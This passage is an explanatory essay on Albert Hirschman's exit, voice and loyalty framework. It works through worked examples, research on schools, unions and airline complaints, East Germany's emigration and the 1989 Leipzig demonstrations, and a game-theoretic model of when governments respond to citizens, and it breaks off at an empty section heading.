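# Exit, Voice and Loyalty as Checks on Organizations and States

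## What are exit, voice and loyalty, and how do they correct an organization?

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert O. Hirschman described how people respond when a firm, an association or a state gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, as when customers switch brands, members resign or citizens emigrate. They can also try to change things instead of leaving, which he called voice and which ranges from a customer's complaint to voting and mass protest. Loyalty is the attachment that makes people slower to leave and can make them more willing to speak up. Scholars in several disciplines have since applied these ideas to schools, trade unions, party politics and emigration.

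Hirschman had experienced exit himself when he fled Germany in 1933 at 17, but his book owed more to a professional embarrassment. Adelman (2020), in *Listen Closely*, an essay for the book's fiftieth anniversary, describes how Hirschman studied a World Bank project in Nigeria in 1966. He filled his notes with farmers' complaints about freight rates and merchants' complaints about tax collectors, then wrote a hopeful analysis that gave those complaints little weight. Civil war broke out soon afterwards. Hirschman went to a research center at Stanford to work out what he had missed. He also began corresponding with Ralph Nader, the consumer activist whose campaign against an accident-prone Chevrolet had helped produce a federal car-safety law in 1966.

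### Lapses, slack and repair

Hirschman assumed that every organization lapses now and then. A capable manager retires, a supplier cuts corners, or officials grow careless, and performance drops by accident. Economists had mostly ignored such lapses because, in a competitive market, a better firm takes over the customers of the one that slipped, and in theory nobody is much worse off. Hirschman thought this wasteful, because those in charge can repair many lapses if they attend to them, and a firm with trained staff and working premises is often worth repairing. He called the return to earlier performance "recuperation".

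Lapses can last because organizations have slack, meaning they can perform worse than they are able to and still survive. A community that lives from one harvest to the next cannot survive a badly run harvest, but a rich one can sustain mediocre firms, schools and ministries for decades. Wealth therefore makes decline easier to withstand and to ignore. Size can have the same effect. Adelman gives the example of the Dutch Republic, whose rulers had to listen to their citizens or risk losing painters and patricians, while the rulers of a bigger power such as France could ignore grievances for longer, until these ended in revolution.

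Economists of the 1960s relied on exit to correct slack organizations and said little about voice. Milton Friedman, arguing for school vouchers, complained that parents who disliked a public school had to use cumbersome political channels, and proposed letting them express their views directly by moving their children elsewhere. Hirschman replied that someone with less training in economics might think the direct way to express a view is to state it. Political scientists overlooked exit. They studied campaigns, lobbying and protest, and where they found none, they assumed people were acquiescent or indifferent, although an unhappy parent or union member might have left. In much of the book, Hirschman tries to persuade economists that voice matters. In a later essay, also titled *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* and first published in 1974, Hirschman (1980) judged that this attempt had been too timid.

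### How exit works

Exit corrects a firm through lost revenue. When quality falls while the price stays the same, some customers notice and buy elsewhere. Managers see revenue drop, look for the cause and, if they find it, fix it. The customers who leave don't have to talk to the firm or care whether it improves.

Whether managers restore quality depends on how much revenue the firm loses. Hirschman called the relation between the loss and the recovery the management's reaction function. In his simple version, managers do nothing after a small loss and restore quality in full after a medium one, but after a large loss the firm fails before any remedy can take effect.

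A hypothetical coach company has 10,000 passengers who each pay $100 a month. Its revenue is $1 million a month, its costs are $900,000 a month whether or not the seats are full, and it has $600,000 in the bank. Its best mechanic leaves, and the coaches begin to run late. Managers attribute any revenue drop of less than 5 percent to the season. If they act, fixing the delays takes six months, and lost passengers stay away until the coaches run on time again.

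| Passengers who leave | Monthly revenue | Monthly profit or loss | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | $970,000 | $70,000 profit | Managers see nothing unusual and the coaches stay late |
| 1,500 | $850,000 | $50,000 loss | Managers repair the service with $300,000 still in the bank |
| 5,000 | $500,000 | $400,000 loss | The money runs out in about six weeks and the company fails |

With these numbers, the company recovers only if between 500 and 2,000 passengers leave. Below 500, managers do not react. At 2,000, the company loses $100,000 a month, which uses up its reserve in six months. A bigger reserve would raise the upper limit, but it may also make managers slower to react.

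This is why Hirschman wanted a mix of alert and inert customers, contrary to the usual view that markets work better the more attentive buyers are. If all 10,000 passengers checked the punctuality figures every morning and left after the first bad week, the company would fail because of a fault it could have fixed. If none of them checked, the coaches would run late indefinitely. With a mix, the alert passengers prompt the company to look for a remedy, and the inert ones' fares keep it in business while it looks. The three-part function is only a sketch. Hirschman did not measure where the thresholds lie for any actual firm, but his argument requires only that they exist.

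### How voice works

Voice starts from the same drop in quality, but some of the people who notice it stay and say so. They may complain to the managers, appeal to someone who can overrule or replace the managers, or try to stir up public opinion. Managers then look for the cause, as they would after a loss of revenue, but this time somebody has told them where to look.

Speaking up takes time, effort and sometimes money, and under a repressive government it can bring punishment. Changing brands usually takes little time or effort. Voice also depends on bargaining power. A single passenger who writes to the coach company may get a form letter, while an employer who buys 1,500 passes a month for its staff will probably get a meeting. So Hirschman expected customers to use voice mainly where a few buyers account for much of a seller's business, or where the purchase is large enough to justify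 the effort. Members of an organization have more reason to use voice than shoppers do, since most people belong to few organizations but buy many things.

Past some point, protest hinders repair. If the coach company's engineers spend their days answering letters, they can't mend the coaches. Hirschman thought that politics, like the market, may work better with a mixture of active and passive people. In the 1980 essay he went further, suggesting that a democracy may benefit from alternating between the mass participation that Jean-Jacques Rousseau considered essential to liberty and the limited participation that Benjamin Constant preferred.

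The same essay corrects the book's account of the effort that voice takes. In ordinary economic reasoning, people leave protest to others because a policy benefits everyone who wants it, including those who stayed at home. Hirschman wrote that the wave of protest in 1970, after the American invasion of Cambodia and the shooting of students at Kent State University, reminded him that people sometimes seek voice for its own sake. Taking part in a movement can be the next best thing to having the policy, and the effort then counts as a benefit. He expected this to happen where the public interest is involved. For example, buyers who would switch products if a food tasted worse would protest if it endangered health.

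Hirschman used shareholders as an example. Under the old Wall Street rule, investors who disliked a company's management were supposed to sell the stock. But in 1970 and 1971, citizens' groups campaigned against General Motors, and students and faculty took up the cause. American universities that held shares in such companies generally decided to keep them and press the management over matters like pollution and racial discrimination, with selling as a last resort. Hirschman said the habit might later spread to ordinary complaints about returns, "for better or worse".

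Hirschman had also underestimated how much exit often costs. A manufacturer that has spent months teaching a supplier to make a specialized part must pay to train another if it switches. Both sides therefore have a reason to talk through their disputes, and some such firms merge, which Hirschman saw as a way to make voice routine.

### What loyalty adds, and where the scheme is loose

Loyalty matters most for people who could leave. A loyal member who sees the organization decline stays for a while, hoping that someone, perhaps himself, will fix it. This delay gives voice time to work, and members who hope for improvement have a reason to use it. Loyalty can also keep the most useful critics inside, where managers may hear them.

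Loyalty has convinced readers least of the three concepts. Adelman calls it the weakest leg of the tripod and says that Hirschman did not think about it much. In a 1974 review, the political theorist Brian Barry called it an ad hoc device for making the equation balance. His worry is fair, because one can credit loyalty after the fact whether people stay silent, stay and shout, or stay and then leave. Barry added that leaving and speaking are separate decisions, which Hirschman's choice between exit and voice tends to hide. People can leave silently or loudly, and they can stay and say nothing. Some also speak long after they have left. James Mattis resigned as US defense secretary in late 2018 over disagreements with President Trump and, as Adelman tells it, refrained from public criticism until June 2020, when his statement prompted other establishment figures to speak.

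In *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, a review published thirty years after the book, Dowding and several co-authors (2000) found the research that had grown out of the book "somewhat disappointing" beside the original insight. Much like Barry, they argued that the scheme looks simple, but each of its terms covers several things that researchers have to separate before they can test anything.

### Learning of discontent and losing by it

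For exit and voice to correct an organization, the people in charge have to learn that others are discontented, and preferably why, and they have to lose something if they ignore it. This division into information and incentive is an interpretation of Hirschman, who did not present them as two separate conditions. It is useful here because exit and voice supply the two in different proportions. Adelman comes close to it when he writes that recovery depends on an organization's incentive and capacity to listen.

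When customers exit, a firm that depends on sales automatically loses revenue, but its managers learn little about why. The coach company's managers know that 1,500 passengers have left, but not whether they left because of the delays, the dirty seats or a new railway line. Hirschman's 1980 essay contrasts the detail that voice provides with the "bareness and blankness of silent exit", and argues that this detail matters most where producers do not yet know how to do the job well. His example is day care for small children, for which demand had grown before anyone had clear standards of quality. Parents who quietly withdraw a child teach the staff very little. By the same reasoning, a patient with a bad filling can just change dentists, while one with a vague and persistent complaint does better to stay with the family doctor and keep talking.

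Sometimes exit doesn't even show that anyone is unhappy. Suppose three coach companies all run late and their passengers keep switching among them in disgust. Each company gains new customers about as fast as it loses old ones, so the managers of all three see steady sales. The book calls this "competition as collusive behavior."

Voice has the opposite weakness. A complaint may explain exactly what is wrong, but a manager can ignore it without consequence unless something backs it up, such as a customer who will leave next time, an election, a regulator or a scandal. Exit does not always hurt managers either. The Nigerian railways, a state enterprise, could lose freight to trucks without much consequence for their managers. According to Adelman, Hirschman found a case that combined a clear complaint with the threat of a damaging loss in the work of the eighteenth-century economist James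 Steuart. Once bankers could move their money abroad, they could tell a predatory ruler to honor his debts, and the ruler faced bankruptcy if he did not listen.

Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2021) tested part of this in *Exit, Tweets, and Loyalty*, using 4 million tweets to or about US airlines. Their earlier working paper, *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty* (2017), models why a firm would respond to a complaint. A customer buys from one of two or more identical firms, and quality sometimes drops after she has paid. She can take the trouble to complain, the firm may offer her a concession, and she then decides whether to stay. If they deal with each other only once, the firm has no reason to offer anything, so she has no reason to complain. If they expect to keep dealing with each other, she can threaten to leave unless the firm makes amends. This works when the concession is worth the trouble of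 complaining to her and costs the firm less than the profit it would lose if she left. A firm with fewer competitors earns more on each customer, so the model predicts more voice in concentrated markets.

The tweets fit the prediction. The working paper covers seven major airlines from August 2012 to July 2014 and compares each airline's good and bad days within the same local market, so lasting differences between markets do not distort the result. People tweeted more on days when more flights ran late, and the increase was larger where the airline dominated the airport. In a sample of replies, the airlines answered over 20 percent of tweets and were most likely to answer customers who came from markets they dominated or who mentioned the frequent-flier program. Gans and colleagues call this last result more speculative because they could see only public replies.

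That is decent evidence that customers report bad service and that airlines pay more attention to the customers whose departure would hurt them most, but weaker evidence that complaints lead airlines to improve their service. In *Exits, Tweets and Loyalty* (2016), a set of slides on the US Federal Trade Commission's website, a discussant of the study pointed out that voice is the outcome in the analysis and asked whether it helps to discipline firms at all. An airline can apologize to a valuable passenger or give her free miles, and still run the same flight late the next day.

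## When does the chance to leave weaken protest, and when does it strengthen it?

While studying the Nigerian railways in the 1960s, Hirschman began to doubt that exit pushes organizations to improve. Farmers in northern Nigeria grew peanuts about 800 miles from the ports. Trains ought to carry a heavy, bulky crop over that distance more cheaply than trucks, but the trains ran so badly that shippers were moving to trucks anyway. The service stayed poor, even though an economist would expect the loss of business to make the railways' management improve it.

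Part of the explanation is that the state owned the railways and their managers could expect the treasury to cover a deficit, so losing customers did them little harm. A public outcry might have worried them more, but the trucks made one less likely, because the shippers who minded the delays most, and would have complained loudest, were the first to switch. Hirschman concluded that the railways might have improved sooner if shippers had been unable to leave. This is a plausible reading of one case, but he had no similar railway without truck competition to compare it with.

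### Those who care most leave first

Hirschman thought the same thing happens in schools. Suppose a free public school drops from 10 points to 7 on some scale of quality, while a nearby private school that charges $4,000 a year stays at 12. One family would pay $1,000 a year for each extra point, and another would pay $300. Before the decline, the private school's two extra points were worth $2,000 to the first family and $600 to the second, so both stayed at the public school. Now its five extra points are worth $5,000 and $1,500, so only the first family leaves. That family is probably the one that would have gone to school board meetings.

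Hirschman argued that losing such parents can hurt a public school more than the drop in enrollment pushes it to improve. The invented figures don't show why a family is willing to pay $1,000 a point. It may care a great deal about schooling, or it may simply be rich. If wealth is the reason, the parents who stay may care just as much but have less money and influence.

How a school reacts also depends on what it loses when a pupil leaves. David Figlio and Cassandra Hart, in *Competitive Effects of Means-Tested School Vouchers* (2014), studied a Florida program that helped children from poor families attend private schools. Test scores rose a little more in public schools that had more private competitors nearby, and the gains began after the state announced the program but before any pupil had used it. The threat of exit apparently helped these schools improve somewhat. Hirschman's pessimism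 fits better where an organization's budget is safe even if its customers leave, as it was on the railways.

Hirschman described a "lazy monopoly", whose managers prefer a quiet life to the largest possible profit. Economists usually worry about monopolists who exploit captive customers, but these managers welcome a little competition because it relieves them of their most troublesome customers. One of Hirschman's examples was the local power company in a poor country. Businesses that can't put up with blackouts buy their own generators or move away, and the remaining customers still have blackouts but less chance of being heard.

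Rulers can also use exit to weaken protest. Latin American governments long encouraged their opponents to go into exile, and Hirschman said one could almost regard the region's generous practice of asylum as a "conspiracy in restraint of voice". Colombia had a law that paid former presidents a pension in pesos if they lived at home and the same number of US dollars if they lived abroad, when a dollar was worth between five and ten pesos.

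Discontent also brings no improvement when customers keep switching among equally bad firms, as the passengers of the three late coach companies did. Hirschman thought that a single supplier might serve these customers better, because they would complain instead of looking for a better brand. This requires a rather unusual market, in which no firm expects to profit from being the only one with a good product.

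Some evidence suggests that people who can't easily leave complain more. Hirschman reports a 1966 survey in Columbus, Ohio, in which the political scientists John Orbell and Toru Uno asked residents what they planned to do about problems in their neighborhoods. Black residents were more likely to turn to political action than white residents of similar status in similar areas. Segregated housing made it much harder for black families to move. Hirschman saw something similar inside political parties, where the most committed members have no other party to turn to. In theory, their party can therefore ignore them and court the center, but these members had enough energy to win the Republican nomination for Barry Goldwater in 1964 and the Democratic nomination for George McGovern in 1972. Both men then lost in landslides, partly because voters nearer the center could vote for the other candidate.

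### Why an unused exit can back up a complaint

Hirschman held that easy exit makes people less willing to use voice, but that the possibility of exit makes their voice more effective when they do use it. People who can't leave, such as prisoners, may complain often, but a manager who knows that they have to stay may lose nothing by ignoring them. The threat to leave has to be credible, meaning that leaving is better than staying on the present terms. It also works only before people leave, since a customer who has already gone can't use it to press for change.

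Loyalty can keep people in that position for a time, and Hirschman treated it as a barrier of limited height. Suppose the first family in the school example is attached to its public school and would give up $1,500 a year to stay. After the drop to 7 points, the private school offers a net gain of $1,000, so the family stays and has a reason to fight for improvement. If quality drops by another point, the net gain rises to $2,000 and the family leaves, so a principal who understands this has a reason to listen now. But if the attachment were worth $10,000, the family would stay through almost any decline, and the principal could safely ignore it. So loyalty helps voice most when it delays exit without ruling it out.

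In *Taking Voice Seriously*, Schoppa criticizes recent theorists who have concluded that people get power only from being able to leave easily. He argues that people can gain influence when leaving is easy and also when it is so hard that they have to organize, but that they have less influence between these extremes. The school example shows why this might happen. Families who could lead a campaign can just manage to leave, and too few leave at once to alarm anyone.

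The most systematic evidence that people use exit less when they have a better channel for voice comes from workplaces. A worker who dislikes a dangerous machine can complain alone and risk the foreman's anger, wait for a colleague to complain, or quit. A union makes the complaint for all the workers and protects whoever raised it. In *What Do Unions Do?* (1984), the Harvard economists Richard Freeman and James Medoff argued that unionized workers should therefore quit less, even at the same wage. Using several American surveys, they compared union and non-union workers with similar pay and personal characteristics. The union workers quit less and stayed in their jobs longer, although the size of the difference varied considerably between surveys. Yet they also reported being less satisfied with their jobs. Freeman and Medoff suspected that unions encourage their members to notice problems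 and talk about them.

The lower quit rate has held up well in later research, but the explanation for it is less certain. Union contracts often reward long service with pensions, extra vacation and protection from layoffs. These benefits give an older worker a reason to stay even if nobody answers her complaints, and comparing workers at the same wage doesn't account for them. The finding that union members are less satisfied with their jobs has held up poorly. In *Now Unions Increase Job Satisfaction and Well-being* (2020), David Blanchflower and Alex Bryson found that the relation reversed in the United States in the 2000s, and union members are now more satisfied than non-members.

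Unions also use exit. Workers can tell managers what is wrong by filing a grievance, and can make it expensive for them to do nothing by going on strike. Strikers withdraw their labor together but intend to come back, so the employer faces a loss that will end once the two sides agree. Few workers can put an employer in that position by quitting individually.

### How East Germany closed and rationed its exit

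East Germany tried nearly every way a state can manage exit. Hirschman (1993) used its forty-year history to revise his own theory in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*.

The German Democratic Republic (GDR) had around 18 million people when it was founded in the Soviet zone of occupation in 1949. By August 1961, about 2.7 million had left for West Germany, many of them young and well trained. Most of those who left in the later years crossed in Berlin, where the border was still open. During this period, those who stayed protested on a large scale only once, on June 17, 1953, when strikes over higher work quotas turned into a nationwide uprising that Soviet tanks put down.

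The departures hurt East Germany's rulers. About 30,000 people left in July 1961 alone, and the country was losing doctors and engineers it could not quickly replace. On the night of August 12–13, the government sealed the border in Berlin and began to build the Wall. Exit had alerted the government to a problem and forced it to respond. But instead of addressing why people were leaving, the government stopped them from leaving, which a firm can't do to its customers.

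Until then, Hirschman's view that voice falls as exit rises, and rises as exit falls, fitted fairly well. As long as the discontented could leave, few of them organized. By the same logic, protest should have grown once they couldn't leave, but for more than two decades it hardly did. The secret police, the Stasi, watched and punished organized dissent. The government also kept a small exit open for its own purposes. In November 1976 it let the singer Wolf Biermann tour West Germany, then stripped him of his citizenship while he was there. Between 1963 and 1989, West Germany paid for the release of more than 30,000 political prisoners, most of whom moved west. Polish and Czech dissidents had no equivalent of West Germany to move to, which may be one reason they built stronger movements at home.

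In a 1974 essay, Hirschman tentatively proposed that a state can control only two of three things: exit, voice and the amount of repression it uses. Fidel Castro wanted little voice in Cuba but didn't want an all-powerful secret police, so he had to let several hundred thousand people leave. East Germany suppressed both exit and voice, so it needed such a force. Expelling or selling some of its critics reduced the repression required.

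Michel, Miller and Peters (2023), in *How Authoritarian Governments Decide Who Emigrates*, studied more than 20,000 pages of East German exit applications to find out whom the government let go. They call its approach a targeted safety valve, in which it released opponents but tried to keep people the economy needed. Active opposition improved an applicant's chances of approval, but it also made punishment for applying more likely. Officials deliberately made the procedure unpleasant. They normally refused a first application to see how determined the person was, and applicants and their relatives could lose jobs or university places. Some applicants tied white ribbons to their car antennas, stayed away from elections or broke the law repeatedly, hoping the authorities would decide that keeping them was not worth the trouble. Applications also helped the rulers identify people who had hidden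 their opinions for years.

The method's flaw became visible in the 1980s. In late 1983 the government gave in to foreign pressure and relaxed its rules, and an additional 65,200 people left in the biggest wave since the Wall went up. Hirschman quotes a Protestant bishop who lamented that they went secretly and silently. In the counties that lost the most people, recorded crime fell at once, as one would expect if the troublemakers had gone. Several years later, political crime rose in the same counties, mostly because more people tried to cross the border illegally. Neighbors had seen who got out and how, and had learned that defiance could work. Pfaff (2006), in *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany*, cites an internal government report in which officials expected one or two new applicants for every exit they permitted.

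### Autumn 1989

In May 1989, Hungary's reforming government began removing the fence on its border with Austria. East Germans could travel to Hungary on holiday, and that summer many went and did not return. About 600 ran across the border during a picnic on August 19, and others moved into the West German embassies in Budapest, Prague and Warsaw. On September 11, Hungary opened the border to all East Germans, and at least 25,000 crossed by the end of the month.

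Mueller (1999), in *Escape from the GDR, 1961-1989*, argues that exit is often the only collective action available to ordinary people under authoritarian rule, and that it can take mixed forms. The several thousand people who camped in the grounds of an embassy in Prague, in front of Western television cameras, are hard to place in either of Hirschman's categories, because they were leaving but also making a public scene. Hirschman borrows the phrase "voice in pursuit of exit" from the historian Rebecca Scott, who used it for a related mixture. In Cuba in the 1880s, many slaves won their freedom by bringing legal charges against owners who had broken a new law on their treatment, instead of running off.

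In Leipzig, a small congregation had met in St Nicholas Church every Monday since the early 1980s to pray for peace. On September 4, about 1,200 people gathered there with banners calling for an open country with free people, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!* (the SED was the ruling communist party). Chronik der Wende's *Monday demonstrations* dates the start of the marches to September 25. Some people in the early crowds shouted "We want out", and others answered "We're staying here". A Berlin newspaper reported in early September that the two camps had marched separately. When Hirschman visited Leipzig in 1992, activists told him that the second slogan could mean "we're staying although we don't like it", or that the government would not get rid of them. By October, marchers surrounded by police were shouting "We want out" simply to get past the cordon.

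| Monday | Marchers in Leipzig, rough estimates | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| September 4 | 1,200 | Refugees are waiting in Hungary and in the embassies |
| September 25 | 5,000 to 8,000 | Hungary's border has been open for two weeks |
| October 2 | 10,000 to 20,000 | The first trains have just taken refugees from Prague to West Germany |
| October 9 | 70,000 | Armed units are waiting in the city |
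| October 16 | 120,000 | Two days later, the party leader Erich Honecker resigns |
| October 23 | 250,000 to 300,000 | His successor, Egon Krenz, has promised reforms |

On October 3 the government ended visa-free travel to Czechoslovakia, closing the main remaining route out. The following night, more trains from Prague passed through Dresden on their way west. Thousands of people tried to reach them at the station and fought with the police. By closing the exit again, the government had brought would-be emigrants and protesters into the same streets.

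On Monday, October 9, many people in Leipzig expected a massacre. The East German parliament had defended the Chinese government's killing of demonstrators in Beijing that June. On October 6, the local newspaper had printed a letter from a militia commander who was ready to defend socialism with weapons if necessary. The authorities assembled about 8,000 police, soldiers and militiamen, and hospitals prepared beds and blood supplies. Roughly 70,000 people marched anyway. Loudspeakers in the city broadcast an appeal for calm from six local figures, including the conductor Kurt Masur and three district party secretaries. Helmut Hackenberg, the district's acting party head, telephoned Krenz in Berlin, who was then in charge of security, but did not get a decision. At about half past six, Hackenberg ordered his units to fall back and to use force only in self-defense. By the time Krenz called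 back to approve, most of the marchers had passed.

Historians still argue about which consideration mattered most. The crowd was far larger than the authorities had prepared for, some militiamen did not want to fire on people they knew, and the Soviet troops in East Germany stayed in their barracks. Whatever the reason, the next march was much less frightening to join. The Wall opened a month later, on November 9. About 340,000 people moved to West Germany in 1989.

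### Why protest grew while people were leaving

People kept protesting in Leipzig in the autumn of 1989 while others were leaving East Germany. Detlef Pollack, a sociologist of religion who was in the city at the time, pointed out that this contradicted the see-saw model, in which exit weakens voice, and Hirschman agreed that the two had worked together. The model did fit the earlier years, when people left quietly and one at a time. In 1989 they left together and on television, which encouraged others who wanted to go to demand it openly. It also alarmed people who wanted to stay and reform the country, who now had to act before too many of their colleagues and neighbors had gone. This second group behaved much like the loyal members in Hirschman's 1970 book, except that other people's exits had prompted them to act.

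Steven Pfaff and Hyojoung Kim tested a more exact version of this idea in *Exit-Voice Dynamics in Collective Action* (2003). They compared emigration with protest across East German counties during the revolution, allowing for the relation to change direction as emigration rose. They expected departures to have two opposite effects. When some people leave, others learn that discontent is widespread and that the government is losing control. But protest also spreads through friends and colleagues, and emigration breaks up those networks. If everyone in a group of discontented people knows everyone else, the departure of a tenth of them removes about a fifth of the connections, and the departure of half removes three quarters. So a few departures can inform people while leaving most of the network intact, but mass departure can leave discontented people without the contacts they need to organize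 a protest.

The counties fitted this pattern. Protest was greater where emigration was higher, up to a point, but it was lower in the counties that lost the most people. This is better evidence than the story of Leipzig alone, because it compares many places under the same government. But it is still a correlation. Bad housing or a hated local official could have caused both the emigration and the protest, and a failed march could have persuaded people to leave.

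Personal networks probably mattered more in East Germany than formal ones. Opposition groups had too few contacts to mobilize a city. In practice they announced demonstrations, and people came with friends and relatives. This doesn't explain how a few thousand marchers became 70,000 in two weeks. In *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, Lohmann studied 42 Monday demonstrations in Leipzig between 1989 and 1991, which she divides into five cycles. She treats the demonstrations as an information cascade, in which people draw conclusions from what others have done and act on them.

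In Lohmann's account, each citizen knew something about how bad the government was, mostly from personal experience, but couldn't tell how typical that experience was. A demonstration revealed some of this scattered knowledge, and people learned more from how turnout compared with their expectations than from its size alone. If everyone knew that Leipzig had 3,000 committed dissidents, they would learn little from a march of 3,000. But if 15,000 marched, 12,000 of them would be people who normally avoided protest, and their neighbors might reasonably conclude that things were worse than they had thought. More of those neighbors would march the next week, and the cycle would repeat. This is why Lohmann considers moderates crucial and discounts the turnout of extremists, who would have marched anyway. Her account also explains why the demonstrations gradually died away, since people had little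 to learn from another march once everyone knew what the government was like.

Karl-Dieter Opp, a sociologist who worked in Leipzig, objected that Lohmann's formal model rests on unrealistic assumptions and lacks empirical input. He thought surveys from 1990 suggested that the protesters had overestimated their chance of changing the government. If so, some people joined because they misjudged the odds, which Lohmann's account of citizens learning the truth from one another doesn't quite capture. But people surveyed soon after winning may have misremembered how hopeful they had been. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a surprisingly large crowd could have taught people something true about their government and still made them too confident of beating it.

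The Stasi had been reporting on the public mood to East Germany's rulers for decades, so a lack of information can't explain why they waited until October 1989 to respond. By then, ignoring the discontent had worse consequences for them. Hospitals and factories were losing staff every week, and the government could have stopped the marches only by shooting into crowds of a size it had not faced since 1953, this time without Soviet tanks. Emigration contributed to both problems by taking away workers and helping to bring out the crowds.

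### A richer Germany next door

East Germany may be too unusual a case to generalize from. Its citizens could move to a bigger, richer and more democratic country that shared their language and regarded them as citizens from the day they arrived. Many had relatives there. Few discontented people elsewhere have such an option. Hirschman had warned in 1974 that the freedom to leave does not always restrain voice. He wrote, citing the sociologist Ronald Dore, that permission to leave Japan was likely to restrain voice there about as little as permission to commit suicide. Where leaving means losing everything familiar, people won't go in numbers large enough to alarm a government or encourage their neighbors.

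The rulers' position was just as unusual. Polish and Hungarian communists could negotiate with the opposition and expect their countries to exist afterward. The GDR had no national identity apart from socialism, so a liberal East Germany would have had little reason to remain a separate state. Hardly any other government depends so much on keeping people in. This dependence made exit a far greater threat to the GDR's leaders and made them more stubborn about reform.

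West Germany influenced voice through personal contact as well as by offering an exit. A program that made it easier for West Germans to visit certain border districts raised the number of visitors there by 13.5 percent compared with nearby districts, and the districts in the program had more days of protest during the revolution. Some of the apparent effect of emigration may therefore be due to contact with the West.

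Communist governments could fall without mass emigration, as those of Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia did in 1989, when the Soviet Union had stopped propping up its allies. Pfaff compares East Germany with these countries and with China. He suggests that where power is very centralized and surveillance coercive, people need a trigger from outside the political system, such as a wave of departures, before they can mobilize. That is hard to confirm with so few countries. Having West Germany as a richer neighbor helps explain why East Germany's exodus was so large and why it threatened the state's existence. It does less to explain why protest varied among East German counties, since they all had the same neighbor. The county study is therefore the evidence most likely to apply elsewhere.

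The people who had chanted "We're staying here" mostly wanted a reformed East Germany. In the free election of March 18, 1990, a conservative alliance that promised quick unification won easily, and Bündnis 90, which represented several of the groups that had led the opposition, got 2.9 percent of the vote. Reunification that October took sixteen million people out of the GDR, most of them without a change of address, and Pfaff calls it a "collective exit from socialism."

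## What makes those in charge respond at all?

East Germany's leaders knew for years that many citizens were unhappy, but did little about it until they had much to lose by ignoring them. Hirschman's original account doesn't fit such rulers well, because he assumed that performance slips by accident and that managers often want to repair it once they notice. In *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, Clark, Golder and Golder (2017) instead model a game in which the government has deliberately taken something from a citizen, such as money or a civil right, and already knows what she wants. They can therefore set aside whether rulers learn of discontent and examine only what rulers lose by ignoring it.

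### One citizen and one government

In the game, the benefit the government took from the citizen is worth 1, and all other values are measured on that scale. The citizen moves first. She can leave, which is worth E to her, or stay silent and carry on as before, which is worth 0. She can also speak up, which loses her c in time, effort and any punishment. If she speaks up, the government either returns the benefit or ignores her, in which case she decides again whether to leave. The government values keeping her at L, which may stand for her political support or the income it expects from her future investment.

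"Loyalty" and "exit" have unusual meanings here. Loyalty means only staying silent, so a loyal citizen may detest the government. Exit includes working less, moving one's savings and even voting against the government, which Hirschman treated as voice.

| What happens | Citizen gets | Government gets |
|---|---|---|
| She leaves at once | E | 1 |
| She stays silent | 0 | 1 + L |
| She speaks and the government responds | 1 − c | L |
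| She speaks, the government ignores her and she leaves | E − c | 1 |
| She speaks, the government ignores her and she stays | −c | 1 + L |

Solving such a game starts with the last decision, since each side can work out what the other would do next. If the government ignores the citizen, she leaves if E is above 0 and otherwise stays. She loses c either way, so it doesn't affect this choice. If she would stay, the government gets 1 + L by ignoring her and only L by responding, so it ignores her. If she would leave, it gets 1 by ignoring her and L by responding, so it responds when L is greater than 1.

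Suppose a government has taken a benefit worth 1 from a citizen. Leaving is worth 0.3 to her, speaking lowers her payoff by 0.2, and the government values keeping her at 1.5. If she spoke and the government ignored her, she would leave, because she would get 0.1 by leaving and −0.2 by staying. The government would then have only the benefit, worth 1, so it returns the benefit to keep her. She expects this, so she speaks and ends up with 0.8.

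If L falls to 0.8 and nothing else changes, the citizen would still leave if ignored, but the government would now ignore her because it values the benefit at 1 and her loyalty at only 0.8. Speaking up before leaving would reduce her payoff from 0.3 to 0.1, so she leaves without speaking up. Clark and colleagues call this government autonomous, and call a government dependent if L is greater than 1.

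In the final case, L is 1.5 again and E is −0.2, so leaving is worse for the citizen than staying. The government can now ignore her and keep both the benefit and the citizen, for a total of 2.5. She would get −0.2 from either speaking or leaving, so she stays and says nothing. The government needs her as much as it did in the first case, but it doesn't have to respond to her because she would be worse off if she left.

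In this game, voice works only if the citizen can credibly threaten to exit and the government depends on her. How much it depends on her varies with the government and the citizen. A government may need its engineers badly and its pensioners hardly at all, and L falls for anyone whose contribution it can replace, for example with oil revenue or with machines that do the same work.

A citizen who has both advantages may still not use them. If the government raises c from 0.2 to 0.8 in the first case, even a successful complaint is worth only 0.2 to her, so she leaves, which is worth 0.3. Clark and colleagues use this to explain why wealthy people under repressive regimes often emigrate when they could have forced the government to back down. Raising c also hurts the government, which ends up with 1 instead of 1.5.

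The game doesn't imply that governments ought to respond. The benefit the citizen had enjoyed might be an unfair privilege that harmed her neighbors, and most people would then applaud a government that ignored her.

### What silence can mean

A dependent government has no reason to take the benefit if it can foresee having to return it. Clark and colleagues therefore add an opening move in which the government decides whether to take anything. In this version, a dependent government takes only from people who couldn't credibly leave, while an autonomous government takes from everyone.

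The citizen in the first case then keeps her benefit and has nothing to complain about, while the citizen in the third case loses hers but doesn't complain because it would be useless. Counting protests would therefore show no difference in how content they are. Research on lobbying has the same problem, because the groups with the most power may hardly lobby. Clark and colleagues mention the Wallenbergs, a Swedish family that reportedly controlled 40 percent of the country's stock market in the late 1990s and whose motto means "to be, not to be seen".

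They also suggest, less convincingly, that the US government rescued the banks in 2008 faster than the car manufacturers partly because finance had more credible exit threats. But the government mostly feared that the banks would collapse, not that they would leave, so the example is better evidence that it depended on the banks than that it responded to exit threats.

*An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* also warns against inferring from the quiet in China or North Korea that those governments can do without their people's support. They may need it and still ignore people who can't leave. East Germany looked like an autonomous state with loyal citizens until Hungary opened its border and East Germans began to protest, which fits the game. By the same logic, people should have gone quiet when the government closed the route through Czechoslovakia that October, but the Leipzig marches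 kept growing. Perhaps people still expected to get out somehow, or perhaps their protest no longer had much to do with a threat to leave.

In the version with the opening move, nobody ever speaks if both sides know everything. Clark and colleagues attribute the voice we do see to uncertainty. A citizen may not know whether her government is dependent. With the numbers from the first case, she should speak if she thinks the chance that it is dependent is at least 2 in 7. If it turns out not to be, it ignores her and she leaves. The government may also not know which citizens could leave. If it values each of them at 1.5, it should give in when at least two thirds of those who complain could leave. The rest are bluffing, but they get their benefit back too, so people who cannot leave have good reason to hide it.

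### Taxes and a ruler's patience

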